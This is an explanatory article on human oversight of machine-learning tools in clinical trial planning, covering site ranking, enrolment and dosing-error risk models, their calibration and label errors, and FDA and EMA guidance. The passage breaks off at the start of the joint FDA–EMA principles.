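# Human oversight of machine-learning tools in clinical trial planning

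## What do planning models do in drug development, and who makes the decision?

A clinical trial tests a treatment in people according to a written plan. New drugs normally go through three phases of trials before a regulator considers approval. Phase 1 mainly tests safety and dose, and Phases 2 and 3 mainly test whether the drug works. The sponsor is the company or institution that initiates a trial and is responsible for it. Many sponsors delegate some or all of the work to a contract research organisation (CRO), a firm that plans and runs trials for others.

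A planning model is a machine-learning model whose output informs a decision about a trial's design, location, resources or start. Sponsors and contract research organisations now build these models. Companies usually describe them as support for expert judgement, with a qualified person accepting, changing or rejecting each recommendation.

### The steps of trial planning

The central document is the protocol, which sets out the treatment, the endpoints (the outcomes investigators will measure), the visit schedule and the eligibility criteria (the rules on who may take part). *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* (Aggarwal and Bhatt, 2026) describes traditional protocol writing as heavily dependent on expert consensus and limited data. Statisticians then calculate the sample size, the number of participants needed for a good chance of detecting a real effect.

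The usual estimate of how long a trial will take is based on its sample size and expected enrolment rate, according to *Predicting clinical trial duration via statistical and machine learning models*. For example, a trial that needs 300 participants and has 60 open sites, each enrolling one patient every two months, will finish enrolling in ten months, or twenty if the sites enrol at half that rate. Trials that wait for events such as death or relapse also need a forecast of how quickly those events will occur.

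The sponsor must therefore find sites (hospitals and clinics, with their investigators) that will actually enrol patients. *Enhancing site selection strategies in clinical trial recruitment using real-world data modeling* (Hulstaert, Twick and colleagues, 2024) describes the common procedure. Staff search databases for sites with a good record, sometimes add figures on where patients live, and draw up a shortlist. They then send each shortlisted site a feasibility questionnaire asking how many patients it expects to enrol. Sites often overestimate, possibly because investigators have not seen the full protocol and have little time to check. *Enrolment patterns in a randomized controlled trial of probiotics* lists late completion and cost over-runs among the consequences of over-estimated enrolment.

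The budget depends on the number of participants, sites and months. Once the sponsor has a protocol, a forecast and a budget, it decides whether to proceed. In practice, the team repeats these steps. Strict eligibility criteria leave fewer eligible patients, so the trial needs more sites. This raises the budget, and the team reconsiders the criteria.

### What the sponsor and the CRO decide, and what each can lose

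The sponsor decides whether to develop the drug, approves the protocol, sets the budget and decides whether to start the trial. The role of the contract research organisation (CRO) depends on its contract. Typically, its feasibility staff propose countries and sites and prepare the enrolment forecast for the sponsor's approval, although the sponsor may also delegate the choice of sites. Under ICH E6(R3), the international standard for good clinical practice, the sponsor and the investigator remain accountable. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* (Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz, 2026) stresses that no contract transfers this accountability to a CRO or a technology vendor.

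The sponsor loses the most from a wrong decision. *Statistical NLP for Optimization of Clinical Trial Success Prediction in Pharmaceutical R&D* (Doane, 2025) describes two losses when a programme advances and then fails: the company has spent money it could have spent on another drug, and patients have taken a compound that does not work or is not safe enough. Trials often fail because they enrol too few patients. *Deep Learning-based Prediction of Clinical Trial Enrollment with Uncertainty Estimates* (Do, Masquelier and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which 19% of trials ended early for lack of patients and 80% missed their initial enrolment goals.

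Estimates of the cost of delay differ greatly. Do and colleagues repeat a figure of up to $8 million in lost revenue per day, while Wójcik and colleagues cite an industry estimate of about $40,000 as the mean cost of a day's delay. The first is an upper limit on lost revenue and the second is an average cost, so the two figures are not interchangeable.

A contract research organisation (CRO) risks less on any one trial than the sponsor does. It may lose fees tied to milestones, have to redo work without pay, or lose the sponsor's next contract. Its incentives can also differ from the sponsor's. A CRO bidding for work has a reason to promise fast enrolment, but if enrolment is slower than promised, the sponsor bears most of the loss from the delay.

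### The main kinds of planning model

| Kind of model | Input | Output | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site ranking | Past enrolment at each site, local patient numbers, staff, research record | Expected patients per site, as a ranked list | Which sites to approach and open |
| Enrolment forecasting | Protocol text, phase, countries, planned numbers of sites and participants | Patients enrolled or months needed, ideally with a range | Number of sites, timeline, budget |
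| Prediction of success | Description of the trial, outcomes of earlier trials | A probability between 0 and 1 | Whether to progress, accelerate or end a programme |
| Protocol risk scoring | Visit schedule, procedures, eligibility criteria | A score or warning flag | Whether to amend the protocol before the trial opens |
| Design comparison | Candidate designs, assumptions, weights for each goal | Designs side by side on power, cost, time and burden | Which design to adopt |
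| Language-model agent | The protocol, plus access to databases and tools | Several of the outputs above, ending in a recommendation | Several decisions in sequence |

**Site ranking.** Hulstaert and colleagues at Janssen built models that predict how many patients a site will enrol in a given study and rank sites by that number. The models use insurance claims covering more than 300 million US patients, along with records of past enrolment, publications and trial experience. The team tested them on sites held back from training, in inflammatory bowel disease and in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. On a scale where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means none, the best model scored 0.46 for bowel disease and 0.37 for myeloma. Ranking sites by past enrolment, a common industry practice, scored 0.13 and 0.16.

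This is a clear gain in ranking sites, but a much weaker one in predicting how many patients each will enrol. In myeloma the model's average error was 2.40 patients per site, slightly worse than the 2.31 of a rule that predicted the same median figure for every site. Hulstaert and colleagues warn that expected recruitment should not be the only basis for choosing sites, and also list research capability, past collaboration and the diversity of a site's patients. Some models include such a consideration. *FRAMM*, for example, ranks sites on both enrolment and the racial diversity of participants, and somebody has to choose the number that sets the weight of one against the other.

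At Pfizer, Do and colleagues trained a neural network on about 9,400 trials to predict total enrolment, and tested it on 1,000 others. The network uses the protocol's text together with facts such as phase, country and planned number of sites. Its average error was 52 patients, compared with 57 for a standard machine-learning method that didn't use the text and 71 for the targets that trial managers had set. Those targets are partly aspirations, so they are not quite equivalent to expert forecasts.

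A second version of the model gives 90% ranges, but these contained the true figure in only 79% of trials. The true figure fell outside the range about twice as often as a planner who took the ranges at face value would expect.

The same group also forecast trial duration by simulation. The simulation gives each site a random start date and enrolment rate, drawn from distributions the model has learned. It then adds up patients month by month until the total reaches the target, and the forecast is the average duration over 1,024 runs. For trials lasting between 6 and 36 months, the forecasts were off by 7.5 months on average, which is still a large error for anyone setting a budget but smaller than the 10.6 months for a method that fits the same distributions to similar past trials.

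**Prediction of success.** Companies want to know a drug's probability of technical and regulatory success before they pay for the next phase. Doane says they usually adjust the industry's average success rate using the opinions of the team's own experts, which is slow and open to the experts' biases. In a doctoral project with financial support from his employer, Biogen, he built a model that instead estimates the probability from the text of public trial registrations. Given one successful trial and one failed one, the model assigns the higher probability to the successful trial 74% of the time. Its squared error was on average 40% lower than that of industry benchmarks. However, the model cannot use safety and efficacy results from a drug's earlier trials, which Doane notes experts can easily do. The comparison with benchmarks does not show whether the model would beat a well-run expert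 panel.

**Protocol risk scoring** is the least documented of these uses. Simple tools apply fixed thresholds to a protocol and flag features such as an intensive visit schedule or tight visit windows. More advanced models learn the warning signs from past trials, and the next section examines one for dosing errors. Wójcik and colleagues cite a scoping review of 142 studies on AI and trial risk, which found that the field was fragmented and had too few tests on future trials. They also cite models, tested on outside data, that score the risk of sites rather than protocols. We found no primary account of a sponsor amending a protocol because of a model's score.

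Sponsors can use planning models to compare candidate trial designs. Aggarwal and Bhatt describe an academic example in which Oikonomou and colleagues re-ran two completed trials as simulations, one on blood pressure and one on insulin resistance after stroke. An algorithm predicted which patients would benefit most and favoured their enrolment. The simulated trials needed 14% to 18% fewer participants and gave comparable estimates of the treatment's effect. A sponsor could use such a result to choose between a conventional and an adaptive design, but would also have to ask, as Aggarwal and Bhatt do, how far findings generalise when the enrolment criteria keep changing.

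An agent is software that pursues a goal by planning steps, calling tools and passing results from one component to the next. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for validating such systems, describes one for selecting trial sites. One component extracts the requirements from the protocol, and the system turns them into selection criteria. It then retrieves operational, commercial and competitor data, ranks the sites and compares combinations of countries. A person must approve the final selection and every later step to activate a site. Staff of AstraZeneca, the CRO IQVIA and the chip maker NVIDIA helped write the paper, so the account is first-hand but comes partly from firms that sell the technology and services involved. The site-selection system is a worked example of the framework, and the paper reports no results from using it in a live trial.

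### How widely companies use them

Developers tested the Janssen, Pfizer and Biogen-funded models on past trials and report no live decision that relied on them. The wider evidence is similarly limited. Wójcik and colleagues scored the evidence for each use of AI in trial operations from 0 to 8, based on the type of study, the realism of the data, integration into real work and reporting of governance. Site selection and feasibility scored 5, and nothing scored above 6, largely because little of the evidence came from ongoing trials. Wójcik's team devised the scale and nobody has validated it, but the overall pattern does not depend on small differences in score.

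Companies probably use planning models more widely than publications suggest, since they have little reason to reveal how they pick sites. Burugupalli and colleagues interviewed 18 specialists from drug companies, research services and AI computing, who discussed applications including site identification, enrolment forecasting and trial design. Wójcik and colleagues found that commercial forecasts of adoption varied substantially, and did not count them as evidence.

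### Three forms of human oversight

The European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI list three approaches to oversight: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) adopts the same three in its 2025 report on drug-safety monitoring, *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance*.

- **Human-in-the-loop** means that a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system.
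- **Human-on-the-loop** means that the system reaches a result by itself and a person checks or monitors it. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, quotes a similar wording from the CIOMS draft.
- **Human-in-command** means that people hold authority over the system as a whole, including whether and when to use it.

Suppose a sponsor needs 40 sites for a trial and has a model that ranks 200 candidates. The sponsor can use three kinds of human oversight at once. With a human in the loop, the feasibility lead accepts or replaces each proposed site before anyone contacts it. With a human on the loop, the software automatically sends questionnaires to the top 60 sites, while the lead watches the results and can halt or correct the process. The human in command is the head of clinical operations, who decides whether to use the ranking for this trial, in which countries, and how much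 weight to give diversity.

Sources use these terms differently. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) match the form of oversight to risk, with on-the-loop supervision for low-risk systems and in-the-loop review for medium- and high-risk systems. Their example of human-in-command is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects a model's predictions of safety risks in a trial. Under the CIOMS wording, that would be a human in the loop. A sponsor's procedure therefore needs to state who does what and when, rather than rely on the label alone.

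### When a model in practice makes the decision

CIOMS asks organisations to consider how much a model's output counts relative to other sources of information. This is a better test of who made a decision than checking who signed it. A model's ranking of sites informs the decision if the feasibility lead also has the questionnaires, knows the sites and has time to compare this information with the ranking. If the lead sees only the ranking and approves it, the ranking in practice determines which sites are chosen.

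The order of the steps also affects what the lead can catch. In the example above, only the top 60 sites receive a questionnaire, so the lead has no independent evidence about the other 140. If the model ranks a good site 150th, that site is dropped before any person has looked at it, and the lead has no way of noticing, however carefully they review the 60.

Predictions of success can determine a decision less obviously, because they are inputs to a calculation. Suppose a drug needs another $150 million of trials and would earn $2 billion if it succeeded. Ignoring the timing of the payments, its expected value is the probability of success times $2 billion, minus $150 million. That is $50 million if the probability is 10%, and minus $10 million if it is 7%. A committee that funds only programmes with a positive expected value would approve the drug at 10% and end its development at 7%. Even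 if the members debate the market and the budget at length, the model's estimate determines the decision if nobody questions those three percentage points.

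## How can a planning model be wrong, and which errors can a reviewer see?

A reviewer who sees only a model's output can catch few of its errors. The reviewer will suspect a score that looks absurd for a familiar trial, or a prediction about a different question from the one the team is deciding. Most errors in training data, labels and probabilities do not show in a single score. To find them, the reviewer needs the inputs, the definition of the label and a record of how past predictions turned out.

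A model for predicting dosing errors, built mainly at the University of Geneva, illustrates each kind of error. Its developers published their data, their code, and detailed counts of right and wrong predictions.

### The Geneva dosing-error model

In *Early Risk Stratification of Dosing Errors in Clinical Trials Using Machine Learning*, Hêche, Ferdowsi and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate, before a trial starts, how likely it is to have a high rate of dosing errors such as overdoses and underdoses. They used 42,112 trials from ClinicalTrials.gov, the public registry run by the US National Library of Medicine. All the trials tested an intervention, had ended and had posted results.

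The registry records adverse events, many of them under standard medical terms. Clinical pharmacologists reviewed 630 such terms and kept 210 that concern dosing. The team counted the matching events in each trial and divided that count by the number of participants at risk. It labelled a trial as a problem if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for this rate exceeded 0.01%. About 4.6% of the trials met this criterion.

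The team trained the model on the 70% of trials that finished earliest, tuned it on the next 15% and tested it on the most recent 15% (6,318 trials). The team had first considered ordering trials by start date, but only the short trials among recent starters have finished, so the test set would have contained too many short, small trials. Ordering by completion date reduces this distortion, but the model can still draw on results that a test trial's planners could not have had, because the trial may have started years before the last training trials ended.

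The final model averages the predictions of two others. One uses structured facts such as phase, number of arms and enrolment, and the other is a language model that uses the registry's text descriptions. The final model has an AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.862, which means it scores a randomly chosen problem trial above a randomly chosen other trial about 86% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The AUC measures only how well the model ranks trials, so a model with a high AUC can still give the wrong probabilities.

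The team sorted the test trials into four risk groups, with cut-offs chosen in advance as rough multiples of the average risk.

| Risk group | Predicted probability | Trials | Problem trials | Share that were problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Under 2% | 3,547 | 22 | 0.6% |
| Moderate | 2% to under 5% | 948 | 26 | 2.7% |
| High | 5% to under 10% | 738 | 58 | 7.9% |
| Very high | 10% or more | 1,085 | 204 | 18.8% |

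Suppose a sponsor sends only the "very high" group for extra review. Reviewers then read 1,085 trials, of which 204 are problem trials and 881 are false alarms. The other 106 of the 310 problem trials get no extra review. If the sponsor adds the "high" group, reviewers have the chance to catch 262 problem trials, but they read 1,823 trials in total, and 1,561 of those are false alarms, about six for every problem trial. The remaining 48 problem trials still get no extra review.

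Those 48 are mostly small trials. Twenty-one had 50 participants or fewer, out of 37 problem trials of that size, and none had more than 500. But the top two groups included 478 of the 536 trials with more than 500 participants, so a flag gave reviewers of large trials very little information.

A better model eases this trade-off only slightly. The model in *Automated Detection of Dosing Errors in Clinical Trial Narratives* (AL-Smadi, 2026) reached an AUC of 0.8725 on a test set of the same size, with the same number of problem trials. Lowering its threshold increased the number of problem trials it found from 81 to 187 out of 310, but reduced the share of its flags that were correct from 34% to 21%.

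### Wrong or stale input data

The simplest error is a wrong entry. If a planner types 30 participants instead of 3,000, the Geneva model will probably return too low a score, and a reviewer who knows the trial is large may question a "low risk" result. If the planner uses last month's draft of the protocol, which had one fewer treatment arm, the score will look plausible, and the reviewer can catch the error only by comparing the inputs with the current protocol. In an agent workflow, the wrong figure may also come from several steps before the recommendation.

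Registry data can also be out of date. The registry's 2016 rules require sponsors to update most fields only once every 12 months, although changes in recruitment status are due within 30 days, according to its summary, *Changes from Current Practice Described in the Final Rule* (2016).

An input can also mean one thing in training and another in use. According to the registry's *Protocol Registration Data Element Definitions for Interventional and Observational Studies*, the enrolment field holds the target number of participants, which sponsors must replace with the actual number once the trial reaches its primary completion date. Hêche and colleagues say they used only information available before a trial began, but they describe this field as the number of enrolled participants, which nobody knows by then. A trial that planned for 600 people and stopped after 40 would appear in the training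 data as a 40-person trial, whereas a planner using the model would enter 600.

Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, measured the effect of this substitution on a related task, predicting whether Phase 3 cancer trials would run to completion. Stopped trials have low actual enrolment because they stopped, so that figure partly reveals the outcome. A standard machine-learning model had an AUC of 0.716 with actual enrolment and 0.556 without it. Planned enrolment, the figure available to a planner, had no predictive value on its own.

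The effect on the Geneva model is probably much smaller. *CaresAI at CT-DEB'26* (Hamnett, Igwezeke and colleagues, 2026) used the same dataset without enrolment or the number of sites, and its best model still averaged an AUC of 0.841 in cross-validation. Neither team compared planned with actual enrolment. A developer could easily do so, because the registry keeps every earlier version of a record. A reviewer looking at a score would have no reason to suspect the problem.

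### Labels that do not measure the intended thing

The Geneva label mostly marks trials that reported at least one dosing error, although it is meant to mark those with an unusually high error rate. This happens because the threshold is very low, at 0.01%. When a trial of *n* participants reports one error, the lower end of the confidence interval is roughly 0.18/*n*. With 200 participants, that is about 0.09%, nine times the threshold. One reported error is enough to label any trial with fewer than about 1,765 participants a problem trial, and the average trial in the dataset had 264.

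Large trials are therefore more likely to receive the label, even if they are run just as carefully. If every participant has a 0.05% chance of a reported dosing error, a trial of 50 people has a 2.5% chance of reporting at least one, and a trial of 500 has a 22% chance. The share of problem trials in the test data also rises with trial size, from 1.2% of trials with up to 50 participants to 4.4% of those with 51 to 200, 11.0% of those with 201 to 500 and 18.8% of those with more than 500.

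Sorting the test trials into these four size classes alone gives an AUC of about 0.77, which accounts for most of the gap between guessing and the model's 0.862. Hêche and colleagues point out that higher-risk groups also contain more problem trials within each size class, so the model does capture something beyond size.

The label also depends on how sponsors report adverse events. They must list all serious events, but other events only if these affect more than 5% of participants in at least one arm of the trial. The registry's *Adverse Event Data Preparation Checklist* lets each sponsor set its own threshold between 0 and 5%. If one participant in 200 takes a double dose without serious harm, the same trial would get the label if its sponsor reported every event, but not if the sponsor used the 5% threshold. The model may therefore partly be predicting which sponsors report thoroughly.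 Hamnett and colleagues add that the label combines errors of different types and severity.

A reviewer who sees "very high risk of dosing errors" cannot notice any of this without reading how the developers made the label. Even people who work with the data can misread it. Each record covers a whole trial, but AL-Smadi describes it as an account of one patient's visit. A flag means that a future trial resembles past trials that reported dosing errors. Under AL-Smadi's description, it would mean that somebody had probably given a patient the wrong dose.

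Models that predict success have a similar weakness. Doane took his success labels from a dataset of about 125,000 drug and biologic trials, described in *Automatically Labeling Clinical Trial Outcomes* (Gao, Pradeepkumar and colleagues, 2024). Software assigned the labels after the fact, so any systematic mistake in them carries over into the model's predictions.

### Selection bias in registry data

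The Geneva team could use only trials with posted results, because the adverse event data come from those results. Gao and colleagues' dataset is about three times as large, which gives an idea of how many trials such a requirement can exclude.

The excluded trials are unlikely to be a random sample. Before the 2016 rules, US law required reporting of results only for trials of products that regulators had approved or cleared. The rules extended this requirement to unapproved products, but only for trials that reached primary completion on or after 18 January 2017. Older records therefore probably contain too few trials of failed drugs, and a sponsor planning a trial of an unapproved drug is using the model for a kind of trial that is under-represented in its training data.

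A planning model's output doesn't show whether the model has seen similar trials before. A score for an unusual gene therapy looks just like a score for a common blood-pressure drug. A reviewer who knows the field can ask how many similar trials were in the training data, but needs someone to provide that number.

### Poor calibration

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. Among trials to which it gives a 10% probability, about 10% should turn out to be problem trials. Calibration is separate from ranking, because doubling every probability from a well-calibrated model would leave the order of the trials and the AUC unchanged but overstate every risk.

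The Geneva model's raw probabilities were far too high, and its training explains much of this. Problem trials are rare, so the team trained the language model on equal numbers of problem and other trials, and gave problem trials extra weight in the structured model. If half the trials in a model's training data are problem trials but the true share is 4.6%, a raw score of 50% corresponds to a real probability of about 4.6%, and a raw score of 70% to about 10%.

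To correct the scores, the team used a standard method called Platt scaling. It fits an S-shaped curve that converts raw scores into probabilities, using trials that the model did not train on:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *b*·*x*))

Here *x* is the raw score, *p* is the corrected probability, and *a* and *b* are the two numbers that make the curve fit best. The curve always rises, so the correction doesn't change the order of the trials or the AUC.

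Without calibration, the model placed 3,191 of the 6,318 test trials, about half, in the "very high" risk group. That group is meant for trials with at least a 10% probability of being problem trials, but only 9.3% of the trials in it were. A sponsor that reviewed the top two groups would have missed only six problem trials, but mainly because it would have had to read 4,144 trials, about two-thirds of the total.

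Calibration lowered the Brier score from 0.090 to 0.041. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a problem trial, 0 for any other), so lower is better. Giving every test trial the same 4.9% probability would score 0.047. The uncalibrated model did worse than this constant prediction, and the calibrated model did about 12% better.

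A reviewer cannot tell whether a single score is calibrated, because a raw 12% looks the same as a corrected 12%. A reviewer who sees a whole batch has a better chance, and might well ask why half the company's trials are rated very high risk. Extreme forecasts are another visible sign of poor calibration. In Fezzi's tests, the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave a probability of exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of trials, and its Brier score was worse than that of a constant forecast. Smaller errors are harder to spot. All four language models Fezzi tested underestimated how many trials would finish, forecasting 66% to 71% on average when the true figure was 75%.

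### Drift

A model can also become less accurate because trials, or the records of them, change after training. In the Geneva data, Hamnett and colleagues found that the full text of the protocol was missing from 81.3% of the training records but only 3.2% of the later validation records. The likely cause is the 2016 rules, which require sponsors to submit the protocol along with the results. Hamnett's team left this text out, partly because they feared that a model would learn from whether a protocol was present rather than from its content. The Geneva model did not use the full protocols either, but a sponsor that added them would need to deal with this change first.

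Gao and colleagues also report that recent trials, from 2020 to 2024, differ from the older ones on which developers train standard outcome models.

Reviewers cannot see drift in a current score. To detect it, somebody has to compare predictions with outcomes over time, which is a task for the quality management system. That comparison has to wait for results, which sponsors normally have a year after primary completion to submit. If a trial starts today and takes three years, its Geneva label will not exist for about four years.

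A language model may do better on old trials because it has read about them, so lower accuracy on new trials does not always mean drift. Fezzi gave GPT-5.5 only the design of each trial, without its name or number, and the model returned the correct eight-digit registry number for 63% of them. When the model predicted completion without the enrolment figure, its AUC was 0.844 on the main test set and 0.647 on trials whose status became final after its training data ended. The newer trials may also have been harder to predict.

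The safest way to test a planning model is to record its predictions before anyone publishes the trial results. In *CT Open*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe a public platform that does this four times a year. They also search news, articles and company filings for early results, because the official registry can lag by years.

### A sound prediction used for the wrong decision

A prediction can be accurate and still mislead a team that uses it to answer a different question. Suppose the Geneva model gives a 600-person trial a "very high" score, and the sponsor tells the team to lower the score. If the team cut the trial to 150 people, the score would probably fall, because smaller trials report fewer errors in total. But each participant would face the same risk of a wrong dose, and the trial might no longer be large enough to show whether the drug works.

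Hêche and colleagues suggest using the score to prompt changes to dosing schedules or monitoring plans. This is a more sensible use, but the model shows only that certain kinds of trial tend to report errors. It does not show which protocol feature causes them or whether changing that feature would help.

A committee could make a similar mistake with a completion forecast by treating the probability of completing a trial as the probability that the drug works. It would then put the wrong number into its expected-value calculation. Fezzi looked at 434 cancer trials that stopped early. The reported reason was lack of efficacy or futility in only 15.7% of them and recruitment problems in 28.1%.

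This is the error reviewers are best placed to catch, because they know what the company is deciding. To catch it, they need a plain description of what the model predicts, but not the data or code.

### How many problems the model and its reviewers find together

Hêche and colleagues present their model as an aid to expert judgement, not a replacement for it, but they did not test the model with reviewers. They report how many problem trials the model flags, but not how many a company using it would catch.

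The total share of problems caught is:

**total detection = s·h + (1 − s)·u**

- *s* is the share of problem trials that the model flags.
- *h* is the chance that a reviewer acts on a true flag.
- *u* is the chance that ordinary review catches a problem trial that the model did not flag.

"Catching" a problem trial here means taking suitable precautions before it starts, since the errors have not yet happened.

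Flagging the top two groups gives *s* = 262/310, or 0.845. Nobody has measured *h* or *u* for this model, so the values below are assumptions. If reviewers act on 60% of true flags and ordinary review catches 40% of the problem trials the model does not flag, total detection is 0.845 × 0.60 + 0.155 × 0.40 = 0.57. The table compares this with other cases and assumes that ordinary review without the model would catch 40% of all problem trials.

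| Assumed case | *h* | *u* | Problem trials caught, of 310 | Total detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | – | 40% | 124 | 40% |
| Top two groups flagged, ordinary review unchanged | 60% | 40% | 176 | 57% |
| Top two groups flagged, less care with unflagged trials | 60% | 10% | 162 | 52% |
| Top two groups flagged, less care with all trials | 40% | 10% | 110 | 35% |
| Only the top group flagged, ordinary review unchanged | 60% | 40% | 165 | 53% |
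| Only the top group flagged, less care with unflagged trials | 60% | 10% | 133 | 43% |

A "low risk" label could make reviewers less careful, a form of automation bias. If *u* falls from 40% to 10%, the company catches 14 fewer problem trials when it flags the top two groups, and 32 fewer when it flags only the top group. Flagging fewer trials saves work but leaves more problems among the unflagged trials, which reviewers now trust.

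False alarms can do more damage. Six out of seven flags in the top two groups are false, so reviewers may start to dismiss them. If *h* also falls to 40%, the company catches fewer problem trials than it would with no model. With *u* at 10%, the model helps only if reviewers act on more than about 45% of true flags.

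## What do regulators ask of human oversight in trial planning?

Regulators in the United States and the European Union have described in some detail how companies should oversee AI that produces evidence about a drug, but they have written much less about AI that helps plan a trial. Site rankings and enrolment forecasts mostly fall outside the AI-specific rules in both places, while a tool that helps set eligibility criteria probably falls within the American guidance. The general standard for running trials, ICH E6(R3), applies whichever tools a sponsor uses.

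### The FDA draft guidance

The fullest advice comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). It sets out seven steps for showing that a model is credible, meaning there is enough evidence to trust its output for a particular use. The agency drew on more than 500 submissions with AI components that its drug centre received between 2016 and 2023, according to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*.

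FDA illustrates only the first three steps. The table applies all seven to an invented case, in which the sponsor of a heart drug uses a model to help decide whether people with reduced kidney function can join a trial.

| Step | What FDA recommends | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Define the question | Can people with moderately reduced kidney function safely take this drug in the trial? |
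| 2 | Define the context of use, including any other evidence the team will consider | The model predicts the rate of serious side effects from past trials. The team will also use a dosing study in people with kidney disease. |
| 3 | Assess the model risk | A wrong answer could injure participants, so the consequence is high. The dosing study keeps the model's influence moderate. |
| 4 | Plan how to establish credibility | Test the model on trials it has not seen, and fix the largest acceptable error in advance. |
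| 5 | Carry out the plan | Run the tests. |
| 6 | Document the results and any departures from the plan | Report that one test trial had no kidney data, so the team left it out. |
| 7 | Decide whether the model is adequate for this use | The predictions prove too uncertain, so the team relies mainly on the dosing study. |

Step 4 covers much of the information a reviewer needs to find the hidden errors described in the previous section. FDA asks how the developers made the labels, whether they calibrated the model, where the training data came from and how they kept the test data separate. It also asks for a confidence interval with every performance figure. FDA may request very little of this for some low-risk models, and all of it and more for a high-risk model.

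In step 4, FDA recommends that if the context of use includes a human in the loop, the evaluation should cover how well the person and the model perform together, not just how well the model performs. For the Geneva dosing-error model, this would mean measuring *h* and *u*, the two reviewer rates that had to be assumed in the previous section.

If a model falls short at step 7, the sponsor can add other evidence so that the decision depends less on the model. The sponsor can also test the model more rigorously, add training data, add controls, change the modelling approach, or reject or revise the model's proposed use. An approval gate would presumably count as a control, but FDA does not say how much risk it would remove.

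### How other evidence lowers model risk

FDA uses "model risk" to mean the possibility that a model's output leads to a wrong decision and so to harm. Model risk combines two ratings. Model influence is how much the model's output counts relative to other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the harm would be if the decision were wrong, and FDA recommends that sponsors also consider how likely that harm is.

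In one of FDA's two hypothetical examples, Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The sponsor now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants from baseline characteristics and lab values, and to send those participants home after dosing. The decision would rest on the model alone, so the model's influence is high. The consequence of a wrong decision is also high, because a participant wrongly classified as low-risk could have the reaction without proper treatment. FDA therefore rates the model risk as high.

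Drug B is an injectable drug in multidose vials, and an AI system checks images of every vial for the correct fill level. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a representative sample from each batch before releasing it. These measurements don't make a wrong volume less harmful to a patient, but they reduce the model's influence, so FDA rates the influence as low and the model risk as medium.

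Checking a sample catches widespread errors more reliably than rare ones. If the AI system misreads every vial in a batch, a few measurements will reveal the problem. But if one vial in 100 has the wrong volume and the system misses it, a sample of 20 vials has only an 18% chance of including such a vial.

A sponsor can use the same method for site selection. In the earlier example, the model alone ruled out 140 of the 200 candidate sites, because only the top 60 received a questionnaire. Its influence over those 140 is as high as in the Drug A example, although the consequences are much milder. The sponsor could lower that influence by also sending the questionnaire to a random 20 of the 140. If 14 of the 140 were good sites, the sample would have about a 90% chance of including at least one of them. The lead's signature on the final list would not lower the model's influence, because it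 adds no evidence about the sites the model dropped.

### The status of the draft

The document was still a draft in autumn 2026. No final version appears in FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, which lists new drug guidances from January to 20 October 2026. Eglovitch (2026) reported in *FDA's CDER agenda includes new guidance on digital health technologies* that the new AI item on the drug centre's agenda for the year concerns manufacturing. Even a final version would not legally bind companies, because FDA guidance of this kind only makes recommendations.

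It is also unclear who will finish the work. In July, Bilodeau reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (2026) that FDA had lost its commissioner, chief AI officer and acting chief information officer. The acting commissioner said AI remained a top priority. Tala Fakhouri, whom FDA had named as a contact for the draft, said it was unclear who now led and governed the agency's AI efforts.

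Under Executive Order 14434, federal agencies, including FDA, now use "Super Intelligence" (SI) in place of "Artificial Intelligence" (FDA, 2026). The change covers official correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, according to RAPS's *FDA to refer to AI as ‘super intelligence’ going forward*. The new term refers to the same technology, so "SI" in an FDA document is not limited to unusually powerful systems.

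### Which planning tools does the draft cover?

The draft covers models that produce information to support regulatory decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Those decisions include FDA's own and the actions sponsors take under an investigational new drug application (IND), the filing that allows a company to test a new drug in people. The draft excludes drug discovery. It also excludes AI used for "operational efficiencies", such as internal workflows, resource allocation and drafting submissions, as long as the use does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results.

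An enrolment forecast falls outside the draft if the sponsor uses it only to set a budget and a timeline. This is resource allocation, and an error wastes the company's money and time. It is less clear whether the draft applies if the forecast also changes the trial's design. Suppose a forecast shows that a trial would need four years to enrol 600 patients, so the sponsor decides to enrol only 400. The forecast then affects how reliably the trial can answer its question.

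Site ranking looks like resource allocation too, because it determines where the sponsor sends staff and money. But sites differ in how well they look after participants, how accurately they record data and which patients they can reach. A ranking based only on expected enrolment could favour a site that recruits quickly but records outcomes poorly. FDA does not say whether the draft covers tools with such indirect effects. If the draft does cover them, the exclusion would apply to very few site rankings, since any choice of sites has some effect on the results. FDA lists resource allocation as an example of an excluded use, which suggests that it had a narrower test in mind.

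Eligibility optimisation uses a model to find criteria that admit enough patients without exposing them to undue risk or obscuring the drug's effect. This use is hard to call operational, because eligibility criteria exclude people whom the drug might harm and limit the patients to whom the results apply. The protocol that contains the criteria is also part of the IND. If a sponsor cites a model's output to justify a criterion, the model probably falls within the draft's scope.

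The case is harder when the model only suggests an eligibility criterion and the sponsor's doctors justify it to FDA on medical grounds, without mentioning the model. The model still influenced who can take part, and the doctors might not have considered that criterion without it, even though the sponsor could argue that the model produced no information for a regulatory decision.

FDA encourages sponsors to ask early if they are unsure whether a use is in scope. It says sponsors can contact its Center for Clinical Trial Innovation about AI in trial design before they submit the design to their IND.

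### The joint FDA–EMA principles

In January 2026, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the European Union, issued ten short principles. EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) lists them as follows:

1. **Human-centric by design:** developers and users "align with ethical and human-centric values".
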